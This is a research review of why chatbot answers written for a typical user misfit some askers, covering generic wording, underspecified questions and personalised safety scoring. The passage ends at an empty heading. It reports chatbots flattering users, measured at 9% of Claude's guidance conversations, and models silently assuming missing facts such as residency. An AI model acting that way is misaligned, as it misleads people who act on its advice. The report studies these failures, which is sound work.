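# How users over-apply general chatbot answers, and what could reduce it

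## General answers and the people they do not fit

People often ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude personal questions, such as whether to try a diet or how much an investor would have left after tax if they sold. The chatbot usually knows little about the person asking, so it often gives a general answer, meaning one written for a typical person that does not account for how this user differs. This does most users no harm, because most people are fairly typical for most purposes. But some users get a misfit, which is advice that is sound for most people but wrong for the person who asked, even though nothing in it is false. A misfit does harm through overgeneralisation, which means applying a claim to people or cases for which it does not hold. The user may do this, or the chatbot may already have done it in the reply.

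### How many people ask

In June 2026, 34% of US adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, according to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. A quarter used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Only about half of adults use chatbots at all, and 50% of those users asked about symptoms, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). The figures depend on how the question is worded. In February, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 20% of adults reported using chatbots for "medical advice" and 10% for emotional support. The growth in use is clearer than its exact level. KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two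 years earlier.

There is less data on financial guidance. In *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, written for the polling firm Gallup, Kemp reports that one in five people who sought financial guidance used AI, though trust in its output was low.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026 and found that people asked what they themselves should do in roughly 6% of them. Health and wellness made up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%; legal questions were a smaller category. The count leaves out questions phrased in general terms, such as "Does intermittent fasting work?", even if the person starts fasting the next morning, so 6% probably understates how often people use Claude's answers as advice.

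### What a question leaves out

People rarely put everything relevant into a first question. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, a chatbot that searches the literature and writes a long report. They selected the conversations in which the user had reworded the question after seeing an answer, and compared the first version with the last. In 176 of 203 pairs, the final question contained information missing from the first. Among those 176, the first question lacked a limit of scope, such as the period, place or population, in 45% of cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. These figures come from three academics who had already noticed a problem, so they can't be generalised to the public, but they show that even researchers can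 fail to realise what a question left out until they read the answer.

Some users are also reluctant to share personal details. Pew Research Center found that 26% of Americans who use chatbots for health are not comfortable sharing personal health information with one. Yet 35% of chatbot users turn to chatbots for health information they are uncomfortable talking about. Some of those users presumably ask the question but leave out the fact that would change the answer.

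Hopkins, Boggust and Suresh, in *Chatbot Evaluation Is (Sometimes) Ill-Posed*, trace missing context in a prompt to three sources:

- **Ambiguous wording.** "What is a bank?" may concern a river or a lender.
- **Absent facts.** The wording is clear, but the reply needs something the user has not supplied, as when someone gives x + y = 36 and asks for z.
- **No stated constraints.** The user has not set out what would count as a good reply. A student revising for a history test and a writer planning a loose retelling might both ask for a picture of America's founding fathers, and want very different pictures.

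The question "Is fasting safe for me?" has all three gaps. It could refer to a diet or to the hours before a blood test, it omits the asker's medicines, and it doesn't specify whether the asker wants to lose weight quickly or in a way that will last. Missing facts are the main reason answers do not fit, because they are harder to notice. A person who meant the blood test and receives a diet plan sees the mistake at once, but a person whose medicine makes fasting dangerous receives a fluent reply on the right topic, with no sign that the medicine was left out.

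*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of gap precisely. A question is underspecified if the known facts leave more than one answer possible. Its degree of underspecification, k, is the smallest number of further facts that would settle the answer whatever those facts turned out to be. A question with k = 1 needs one good follow-up, but a question about fasting may well need more, since medicines, past illness and pregnancy can each change the advice. The researchers built 5,251 underspecified problems in fields from logic to medicine and found that models did worse as k grew. The models detected that something was missing but underestimated how much. In logic problems with two facts missing, their estimates were too low about four times as often as too high. They also tended to stop asking questions before they had enough information.

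### How the typical case fills the gap

A language model generates text one word at a time, choosing each according to probabilities learned from a large body of writing, as Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025) explain in *Ask ChatGPT*. If a prompt about fasting does not mention insulin, it does not make a passage about insulin especially likely, so the answer will probably resemble what people write about fasting for general readers. Later training on human ratings can teach a model to ask for details first or to add exceptions, but a rater who sees only the short question cannot know which exception mattered to the person who typed it.

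The substitution is clearest where the right answer can be calculated. Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, tested models on Indian mutual funds, where the proceeds of a sale depend on whether the investor lives in India. When they removed residency from the investor's profile, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the figure for a resident in all 20 runs and never mentioned that residency was missing. In a separate test, users asked about the return of someone "investing since 2021" without saying whether the money had gone in monthly or all at once. All 81 answers that did not mention this ambiguity assumed a lump sum.

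These results show how the failure arises, not how common it is, because the researchers chose Gemini 3.1 Pro for the residency test after it had failed in trial runs. Two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, looked up the decisive fact unprompted and answered correctly in all 20 of their runs. However, they had a customer record to check, whereas a chatbot talking to a stranger has to ask. Wen and colleagues tested three agents on research questions with details deleted. Most often the agents went ahead without any sign of having noticed. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and continued instead of asking the user. These agents, one of them built on GPT-5.4, are no longer the newest.

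Guessing also persists because it often works. Huang and colleagues note that in MediQ, an earlier test based on medical dialogues, a mid-sized model answered roughly 60 to 70% of cases correctly from the incomplete opening information alone. A developer who counts only final answers would see a respectable score, even though the patients with unusual circumstances would be among the cases the model got wrong.

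### One answer, three people

The sentence "intermittent fasting helps people lose weight" is a generic statement, a claim about a whole category with no "all", "most" or "some". It is sound as a general claim, because many people who limit their meals to certain hours eat less and lose weight. Suppose three people ask a chatbot whether fasting is a good way to lose weight, and each receives that sentence and a plan for eating only within an eight-hour window each day.

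For a healthy adult the answer fits. The likeliest bad outcome is hunger and an abandoned diet.

The second person injects insulin for diabetes. Insulin lowers blood sugar whether or not a meal follows, so a dose set for regular meals can push it dangerously low when the person skips one, which can cause confusion, fainting or seizures. Some people on insulin can fast safely once a doctor has adjusted the dose. This person needed advice to speak to the prescriber before changing anything.

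The third has recovered from an eating disorder. The plan's fixed hours without food resemble the restriction that was part of the illness and can set off a relapse. Weight loss may also be the wrong aim for this person. All three might lose weight on the plan, so the original sentence could be true of each of them. But for two of them, "you should do this" does not follow from "this works".

How many people are in the position of the second and third depends on who asks. Let p be the share of adults for whom a piece of advice is wrong, and let r be how many times as likely they are to ask as everyone else. Their share among those asking is then

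rp / (rp + 1 − p).

Suppose, for illustration, that the advice is wrong for 5% of adults, and that those adults are three times as likely as others to ask. They would make up 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.95), or about 14%, of the people asking. Among a million people asking, about 136,000 would receive advice that is wrong for them, compared with 50,000 if everyone were equally likely to ask.

The estimate depends mainly on r, which nobody has measured for this question. It could be above one, since doctors often urge people with type 2 diabetes to lose weight. It could also be below one, since people whose clinic has already warned them against fasting have less reason to ask. If they were a third as likely to ask, the figure would drop to about 17,000. Age matters too. Pew Research Center found that 44% of adults under 30 use chatbots for health, but only 17% of those 65 and over do. Illnesses of old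 age may therefore be rarer among the people asking than in the population, and eating disorders, which often begin in youth, may be more common. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports some of the largest increases among adults aged 45 and older, so the age mix may be changing.

The 136,000 figure is also not a count of injuries, since some of those people would mention their insulin and others would ignore the reply or check it with a nurse. The calculation shows only that an answer can be right for 95% of adults but for a noticeably smaller share of the people who receive it. This is one reason some researchers now score how safe an answer is for particular users.

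### Misfit, error, invention and flattery

A misfit answer is right for some of the people it addresses and wrong for others, while a plain error is wrong for all of them. The Indian fund tests include both. In one case, a resident who sold a holding would receive Rs. 552,835, but a non-resident would receive only Rs. 536,350 because the fund must withhold tax. Quoting the resident's figure to the non-resident is a misfit. In another case, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 applied a capital gains rule that India had replaced in July 2024. This was a plain error because no investor selling in 2026 could use that rule.

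Hallucinations are false or fabricated statements that a chatbot presents with confidence. An answer can fit a user poorly without containing any. When Wen and colleagues removed details from questions, the answers met the original need less well, but the share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly. Fact-checking can therefore catch hallucinations but miss answers that do not fit the user. Yadav and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol the data and a description of every data field, then asked it to judge answers. It still passed 42 of 52 answers that had chosen one reading of a vague question without saying so. This was somewhat reasonable, since each answer was true under the reading it had chosen.

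Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user too readily instead of challenging a mistaken view. Using an automated classifier, Anthropic found it in 9% of Claude's guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. Flattery was not the problem for the three people asking about fasting, because they offered no opinion to agree with. But flattery and ill-fitting general answers can overlap when a user tells one side of a story. A chatbot that agrees a partner is at fault, based only on the user's account, is both flattering the user and assuming facts it does not have.

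Over-reliance, unlike all of these, is something the user does. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, describe it as relying strongly on an answer when making a decision, even when the answer is false. An answer that does not fit the user may still be true, so here over-reliance has a wider meaning, which is acting on an answer that one should have doubted or checked. (Wang and Kantarcioglu use the word to mean the loss of skill and critical thinking through habitual use.) A person can over-rely on advice that happens to fit, and can also be harmed by advice that does not fit, even after taking reasonable care. It is hard to say how much a user should doubt a reply that gives no hint of a missing fact, and much of the disagreement about where the problem lies depends on this question.

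### Four views of the problem

Some argue that unqualified general sentences lead readers to think a claim covers more people than it does. Others say better wording would not be enough, because no single answer can be safe for users whose circumstances differ. A third group sees trust as the main problem, because people act on chatbot advice they ought to question. Sceptics reply that the danger is overstated, since many users check what they read or know when a general answer does not apply to them, and such an answer may still be better than the help they would otherwise have had.

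## The case that general wording misleads readers

The sentence "intermittent fasting helps people lose weight" leaves out how many people fasting helps, and many philosophers and psychologists of language think readers assume too many. If they are right, a chatbot can mislead users with a true, well-supported claim, because without a word such as "some" or "most" the claim seems to apply to nearly everyone. The argument began with experiments about ducks, lions and invented animals, and researchers have since applied it to scientific findings and to the way chatbots report them.

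### How generic statements tolerate exceptions

In *Do ducks lay eggs?*, Khemlani, Leslie and colleagues use examples to show that none of the usual quantifiers, such as "all", "most" and "some", captures what a generic statement, or generic, means. "Tigers are striped" is true although a few albino tigers have no stripes, so it does not mean "all tigers". "Most" is also wrong, because people accept "lions have manes", although only mature males have them, and "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes do. "Some" is too weak, since some birds are female but "birds are female" sounds false. Even a large majority is not always enough, since over 80% of books are paperbacks but "books are paperbacks" also sounds false.

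The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie, who co-wrote the paper, thinks people accept a generic for any of three reasons. The property may be characteristic of the category, as laying eggs is of ducks. It may be striking or dangerous, in which case a few examples are enough. Or most members of the category may have it, as most cars have radios. She argues that generics express the mind's most basic way of generalising, which does not involve counting cases. Children use generics at least a year before they use explicit quantifiers.

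Other researchers think people do weigh numbers, but more than one of them. In 2022 Ryu and colleagues asked people to rate generics and fitted a formula to the results. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, recomputed it from the published ratings. For sentences that ascribe a feature to a category, it is

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC.

A is the acceptability of the sentence, from −3 (definitely reject) to +3 (definitely accept). P (prevalence) is how likely people think it is that a member of the category has the feature, from 0 to 100. C (cue validity) is how strongly the feature points to this category rather than a similar one, from −3 to +3. For example, a mane points strongly to a lion, but being male does not.

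If a feature has a prevalence of only 10 and a cue validity of 0, A is −1.41 and people tend to reject the sentence. If the cue validity is 2.5 instead, A rises to 1.24 and they tend to accept it. The formula comes from sentences about things like ducks and dolls, but similar reasoning may apply to treatments. "This cream clears the rash" could sound true even if the cream works for only one patient in ten, as long as hardly anything else works. Most readers would then accept a sentence that doesn't hold for nine patients in ten.

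Prevalence and cue validity account for only 55% of the variation in people's ratings, so other factors matter too. *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* describes theories in which context is one of them. Under these theories, people may accept a sentence such as "adults need 7 hours of sleep", a common form of health advice, partly because accepting it is good for their well-being.

### Why people accept "all ducks lay eggs"

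People sometimes ignore quantifiers. Khemlani and colleagues asked 28 Princeton undergraduates to judge sentences as true or false. When the property was characteristic, 89% of answers accepted the generic version, such as "ducks lay eggs", and 46% accepted the version with "all", such as "all ducks lay eggs", although male ducks lay none. When the property was merely common or striking, only 7% accepted the version with "all".

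This was a small exploratory study, but Leslie and colleagues found the same pattern in 2011. *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, a critical review by Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues, reports that 51% of participants accepted sentences like "all ducks lay eggs", compared with 13% for sentences like "all books are paperbacks". Most participants knew that male ducks do not lay eggs. When the researchers tested this knowledge first, acceptance fell from 51% to 19%, which suggests that many people knew the relevant fact but did not think of it.

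A chatbot user could make the same mistake. People who inject insulin may not think about it while reading about fasting. The comparison is imperfect, because anyone can work out that male ducks lay no eggs, but a patient may never have learned that insulin makes skipping meals dangerous.

Leslie proposes that people treat a sentence with "all" as a generic because generics are easier to process. Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and colleagues think people instead narrow the group that "all" refers to, as they do in ordinary conversation. If someone says "There was rhubarb in the pie. Everyone developed a rash", listeners take "everyone" to mean the people who ate the pie. To compare the two explanations, the researchers put sentences such as "all tigers have stripes" and "each tiger has stripes" after short stories, including one about a zoo whose tigers were white. If people were treating these sentences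 as generics, their error rates should have been similar for every quantifier. The rates differed in the way the narrowing explanation predicted.

Accepting "all ducks lay eggs" may therefore be a normal way of interpreting loose speech rather than a failure of reasoning. But when the sentence is advice, a reader who narrows "people" to a sensible group still has to decide whether they belong to it, and nothing in the sentence helps them decide.

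### Weak evidence and broad readings

In 2010 the psychologists Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman compared how much evidence people need to accept a generic with how much they infer from one. They used invented animals called lorches so that participants had no prior knowledge of them. In one task, participants learned that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of lorches had purple feathers and then judged whether "lorches have purple feathers" was true. In the other, they read the sentence and estimated what percentage of lorches had purple feathers. According to Neufeld and colleagues, the levels at which people accepted the sentence averaged about 69%, but people who were given the sentence estimated about 96%. For "most lorches have purple feathers", the two figures were almost the same, at about 77% and 78%.

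General wording could exaggerate a claim as one person passes it to another. Suppose a diet helps 60% of the people in a trial and a researcher writes "the diet helps people lose weight". The trial supports that sentence, but a reader who takes it to mean that the diet helps nearly everyone believes something the trial did not find.

Later work by Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal suggests that the gap is real but not unique to generics. They objected that the 2010 study averaged the percentages at which people accepted a sentence. "Most lorches" is true at 70% and at 90%, which average 80%, even though anything above half is enough. Averaging therefore hid the gap for "most" and probably understated it for generics. When the researchers instead asked participants for the lowest percentage at which they would accept each sentence, they also found a gap for "most", "some", "usually" and "typically".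 Neufeld and Del Pinal co-wrote the review that reports these results, so it is not an independent source on the dispute, but the flaw in the averaging is easy to verify.

In a related experiment, Hoicka and colleagues told children and adults about an invented group called Zarpies. Participants expected a newly introduced Zarpie to sleep in tall trees whether they were told that "Zarpies" do or that "most Zarpies" do. This inference is close to the one a chatbot user makes in going from "this helps people" to "this will help me".

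People who want to be understood seem to allow for this asymmetry. Reuter and colleagues found that cooperative speakers, choosing from several sentences, tended to pick the one that implied a percentage closest to what they wanted to convey. When their goals conflicted with the listener's, speakers chose sentences that exaggerated the percentage if that served them. So the asymmetry may do little harm between people who choose their words carefully, and more when the speaker is careless or benefits from being misread.

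Researchers also disagree about how much a property's danger affects whether people accept a generic about it. Cimpian and colleagues found that people accept generics about dangerous properties on weaker evidence, but Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, concluded from three preregistered experiments that earlier work may have overestimated the effect. Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and colleagues found that people were less willing to extend striking properties than neutral ones to a new member of a category. If the same is true of medical claims, readers may apply "this drug relieves pain" to themselves more readily than "this drug causes liver damage". Nobody seems to have tested this with chatbot answers.

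### How chatbots broaden research findings

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found that many chatbots turn careful claims into generic ones, which makes the effect of generic wording on readers more important. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 summarised 200 abstracts of scientific papers, half from medical journals and half from general science and behavioural science journals. The other 600 summarised full medical articles.

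Two coders checked each original and each summary for three kinds of broad conclusion:

- **Generics.** The text describes a result as if it held for a whole category, as in "parental warmth is protective", instead of for a stated number or group.
- **Present tense.** "The treatment reduced pain" concerns the people in the study, while "the treatment reduces pain" extends to people now.
- **Recommendations.** A finding that patients benefited from a therapy becomes advice to use it.

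A text with at least one of these counted as generalised. A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, and largely agreed with the other two researchers.

In one example, the original abstract reported that weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but did not affect their body mass index. The summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for improving blood sugar control in such patients. It left out the doses, the time limit and the body mass index result, which a teenager hoping to lose weight on the drug would have needed to know.

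The table shows the share of texts with a generalised conclusion, based on the 100 medical abstracts. The accuracy request was an instruction to the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Plain request | Accuracy request |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
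| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more common in every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model to avoid inaccuracy may backfire, much as telling people not to think of something makes them think of it, but they did not test this. Asking the model to work step by step made no significant difference overall. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At the lowest temperature, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at a more typical one. Ordinary users of a chatbot's website usually cannot change this setting.

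Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude models because they found that the models' summaries did not differ significantly in breadth from the original texts. The table supports that advice less than it seems to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4.5 differed by one summary in a hundred, yet the researchers counted only ChatGPT-4.5 as significantly broader than the originals. Claude's summaries also grew broader from one version to the next, as did Meta's.

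For the full articles, the researchers compared three of the systems' summaries with ones that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. This does not mean broad conclusions were 4.85 times as common, because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A rise from 20% to 80%, for example, is fourfold but multiplies the odds by 16. The experts were writing for doctors, so they may have been more careful than a press officer or journalist would be.

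The coding measures departures from the original wording, some of them slight, rather than factual errors. One abstract said that surgery "was associated with" a lower rate of cancer among adults with obesity. DeepSeek wrote "is associated with" and still specified adults with obesity. The researchers counted this as an overgeneralisation, but it would hardly mislead a patient. The last tests were in March 2025, so these rates may not hold for current chatbots. The models were also given a paper that stated its limits, whereas a chatbot answering a question about fasting usually has to supply the limits itself.

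### Why a model might prefer the broad version

Scientists, doctors and journalists often use generics, so a model trained on their writing will learn to use them too. Peters and Chin-Yee think later training may strengthen this tendency, because people who rate a model's replies may prefer confident, widely applicable answers to precise and complicated ones. This would fit their finding that newer models produced more broad conclusions than older ones, though they did not examine how any company trained its model.

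Language models may also process generics in some of the ways people do. In *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*, Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2024) generated about 370,000 examples and exceptions for some 17,000 generics (for "birds can fly", sparrows are an example and penguins an exception). They found that language models, like people, confused generics with statements about all members of a category, and sometimes had trouble reasoning about the exceptions.

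Abassy and colleagues gave twelve models the rating task that Ryu and colleagues had given to people. The models weighed prevalence against cue validity roughly as people do, though less clearly. Their ratings depended most on whether they judged the sentence to be factually true. Factual truth is a poor guide to whether a sentence suits the person asking, since "fasting helps people lose weight" is true as a generic and would pass no matter who asked. However, when the smaller models explained why they rejected a sentence, they often objected that it was inaccurate or claimed too much. This shows that they could identify problems of scope, at least when asked to judge a sentence.

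### How laypeople, scientists and models read the same findings

In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested whether wording changes how people read real findings. They wrote each of 18 conclusions from recent psychology and medical papers in three ways. One version was a generic, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", one was in the past tense, and one had a hedge, either "might" or "the study suggests that". Each participant saw all 18 findings, six in each wording.

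Participants rated every finding on three five-point scales: how widely it applied (from only the people studied to all people), how credible it was, and how likely they were to engage with it by reading more, sharing it or using it to inform their thinking. Of the 432 participants, 192 were laypeople, whom the researchers defined as having no degree above a bachelor's, and 240 had higher degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. The researchers also collected 50 responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

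Across all groups, people rated a finding as applying less widely when it was in the past tense (0.36 points lower than the generic) or hedged (0.30 points lower). The groups also rated the generics differently. The table shows each group's average difference from laypeople, in points on the five-point scale.

| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility | Likelihood of engaging |
|---|---|---|---|
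| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

The researchers had predicted that laypeople would give the highest ratings, but both models rated higher than laypeople on every scale. Some of the difference may be reasonable. DeepSeek often cited related research or scientific consensus to support its ratings, and a finding confirmed by many studies does apply more widely than a single study can show.

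Participants found past-tense findings slightly more credible than generics, by 0.05 points, and hedged findings less credible than generics, by 0.14 points. On this evidence, scientists have little reason to worry that narrowing a claim by putting it in the past tense will make it less persuasive.

At the end of the survey, the researchers asked which wording would best report a statistically significant result of medium size. Of the 345 people who chose one, 64% preferred "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", 16% the past tense and only 6% the generic wording. Many called the generic wording overconfident, and some complained that "might" was too vague to be informative. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic wording in 52% of its responses, one of which described it as "easiest for non-expert audiences to interpret and use". DeepSeek's choices were closer to those of the human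 participants, with 56% for "this study suggests" and 4% for the generic wording.

These results support the view that wording affects how broadly people read a claim, but Peters and colleagues warn that advising authors to use the past tense may not reliably stop lay readers from overgeneralising. Laypeople rated past-tense findings as much more widely applicable than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. The study's laypeople were unusually well educated (all but 13 of the 192 had a bachelor's degree), so it may underestimate the difference between specialists and the public.

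### How much of the harm comes from wording

Readers can rate a claim as broad without acting on it. The study's measure of engagement, which came closest to action, hardly changed with the wording. On a five-point scale, it was 0.05 points lower for the past tense than for the generic and 0.07 lower for the hedged version. The measure also recorded only what participants thought they would do with a sentence about a stranger's research, when they had not asked for advice and had no decision to make.

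The ratings of breadth are also hard to interpret. A participant who rates "statins reduce the risk" as applying to nearly everyone may believe that it does, or may only be reporting how broad the sentence sounds. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the two. They argue that participants were doing more than noticing breadth, since the past tense lowered ratings of breadth but raised ratings of credibility. But narrower claims are easier to believe, so participants who only noticed the difference in scope could have given the same ratings. Some of the findings also fit the scale badly. "Patients with endometriosis are at greater risk of infertility" cannot apply to all people, and it is unclear how a careful reader should have rated it.

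Scientists also make broad claims, so a chatbot's broad claim may accurately reflect its source. Of the 200 abstracts that Peters and Chin-Yee used, 108 already contained a generalised conclusion. These were 20 of the 100 medical abstracts and 88 of the 100 from other journals. Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the evidence justified those conclusions. Other studies have found scientists using generics even when their samples were small and unrepresentative.

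Psychologists and biomedical researchers distinguished more sharply than laypeople between the generic and past-tense versions of a finding. If scientists used generics as shorthand and their colleagues supplied the missing limits, specialists should have read the two versions as meaning much the same. They seem to notice when a generic claims too much, yet generics remain common in their fields, perhaps because they are short and journals have limited space. If specialists also expect the public to read generics as cautiously as they do, some of the overgeneralisation that users get from chatbots begins in scientists' own writing.

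Avoiding generics altogether would have drawbacks. Leslie and others have proposed avoiding them when talking about social groups, because sentences such as "women are submissive" can make a social pattern seem like part of a group's nature. Zhu (2026), in *How Should AI Talk About Us?*, found that ChatGPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, hedged or refused such statements inconsistently. This included statements of well-documented patterns, such as the claim that women are more likely to be attacked when walking alone at night. A chatbot that does not state such a pattern withholds information that people may need, for example to recognise an injustice or plan a journey home. Zhu proposes allowing generics about social groups if the chatbot clarifies their scope. The trade-off also applies to medical advice, where a reply that lists every exception to "statins reduce heart attacks"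 might leave a worried patient unsure whether statins work.

Better wording would also have done little for the people in the fasting example. Suppose the chatbot had written "intermittent fasting helps most people lose weight, but not everyone". That sentence addresses the main complaint against generics, because it has a quantifier and allows for exceptions. But the exceptions are people who do not lose weight. Someone who injects insulin could understand the sentence correctly, rightly expect to lose weight, and still not learn that their medicine makes fasting dangerous.

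## The case that one answer cannot suit every user

Some researchers who test the safety of AI models think a chatbot that answers for an average user will fail some of the people who ask, however carefully it words the reply, because the same advice carries different risks for different people. They also criticize safety tests, which usually rate an answer without considering who received it. A chatbot could pass such a test and still give a person on insulin the same fasting plan as everyone else.

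Most safety tests cover dangers that depend little on the user, such as help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) argue that personal advice needs a test of how safe it is for the particular person who acts on it. They compare context-blind scoring, which rates an answer's safety for an unspecified user, with context-aware scoring, which rates it for a particular user whose circumstances the rater knows. Testing for an average user is good enough if the two scores agree, but if they differ, it understates the risk to some users or overstates it for others.

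### Scoring the same answer twice

The first of their two studies had four steps:

1. **Questions.** The researchers collected 2,700 Reddit posts on eight themes, four in health and four in personal finance. A language model turned the posts into plain questions without personal details, and two researchers chose six for each theme.
2. **Profiles.** People with postgraduate degrees who reported working in healthcare or financial advice invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. Each profile had 14 facts, including age, income, debt, health and family situation. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as illness, debt and isolation.
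3. **Answers.** GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without seeing any profile.
4. **Scores.** Another model, OpenAI's o3, acted as the judge. It rated how likely the answer was to cause harm, how severe the harm could be and how good the answer's safeguards were, then gave an overall score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). It did this once without the profile and once with it.

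The table shows the average overall scores.

| Answers | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
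| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |

When scoring took users' circumstances into account, the safety score of advice for highly vulnerable users fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users with low vulnerability it rose, especially for financial advice, so scoring without that context had slightly underrated how safe the advice was for people with money and support. For users in between, health advice scored up to one point lower and financial advice scored about the same.

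One question was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The answer recommended eating a little less, weighing oneself once or twice a week and measuring one's waist every two weeks. The judge gave it 5 without a profile, but only 2 or 3 for a 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia. Kempermann and colleagues explain that tracking weight like this can trigger a relapse. The answer's last line did advise anyone with a history of disordered eating to check with a health professional, but the researchers object that it came only after detailed instructions for restricting food. If that is the objection, part of the problem was the order, and putting that line first might have helped her without making the answer worse for anyone else.

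A second case is harder to judge. A delivery driver with two children earns $18,000 a year, owes $3,500 on credit cards and has no savings. He asks what to do with a small inheritance, and the answer suggests a savings account while he decides. If his cards charge 20% and the account pays 4%, each year of waiting costs him about $560. The answer also recommends paying off expensive debt, but it lists an emergency fund first, with six to twelve months' expenses for people with irregular incomes. Building that fund might use up the inheritance before he pays off any debt. Some financial advisers might still want a single parent with unpredictable earnings to keep some cash. No adviser checked the judge's score of 2 or 3.

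The lack of expert checking affects the whole study, and it is more serious because the instructions allowed the judge to score one point lower for highly vulnerable users and one point higher for users with low vulnerability. Up to half of the two-point drop could therefore come from the instructions rather than the answers. Kempermann and colleagues accept that the exact numbers depend on the judge and its instructions, but they consider the direction robust because it appeared in both fields and for all three models. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since the same judge produced all six results with the same instructions. The professionals had also designed the vulnerable clients as people whom bad advice would hurt. The study makes a good case that an average can hide large differences, but it cannot show how many real users are in the position of the teenager or the driver.

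### Adding personal facts to the question

Real users may mention some of these facts. In their second study, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from each profile to the question and scored the new answers. They added the facts in two orders, one starting with those that professionals had ranked as most relevant to safe advice and the other with those that regular chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention.

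With five facts, the context-aware score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to just under 4. When the most relevant facts came first, the remaining gap between context-blind and context-aware scores was 1.3 to 1.4 points for health and 0.7 to 0.9 for finance.

The order made no significant difference, mainly because the two rankings were similar. On average, the professionals' and users' top five shared 4.5 facts for health themes and 3.75 for finance. This suggests that people know roughly what an adviser needs to hear, though what they say in a survey may differ from what they type into a chatbot. The order could still matter to someone who mentions only one fact. For questions about diet and weight, professionals ranked health first but users ranked age first, so a user who mentioned only their age would leave out the anorexia.

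Professionals did not always agree with one another either. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), their rankings scored 0.84 for debt but only 0.15 for alcohol, drugs and other risky habits. Designing a chatbot that asks for the right facts is hard when experts disagree about which facts matter.

Some of the remaining gap may again come from the scoring. The judge had all 14 facts, while the model answering the question had at most five. The judge could still take off a point for vulnerability, however well the answer suited the user.

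In a larger test, personal facts helped more. Wu, Sun and colleagues, in *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, built 14,000 scenarios in areas such as health, money and relationships, and gave six models each question either alone or with ten facts about the user. The facts raised the average rating from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5. Relative to the length of each scale, this is roughly twice the gain that Kempermann and colleagues found. The models had twice as many facts to work with, but the ratings were also different, covering empathy and tailoring as well as sensitivity to risk. A kinder or more personal answer could therefore score higher without being any safer.

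### When the model knows and answers anyway

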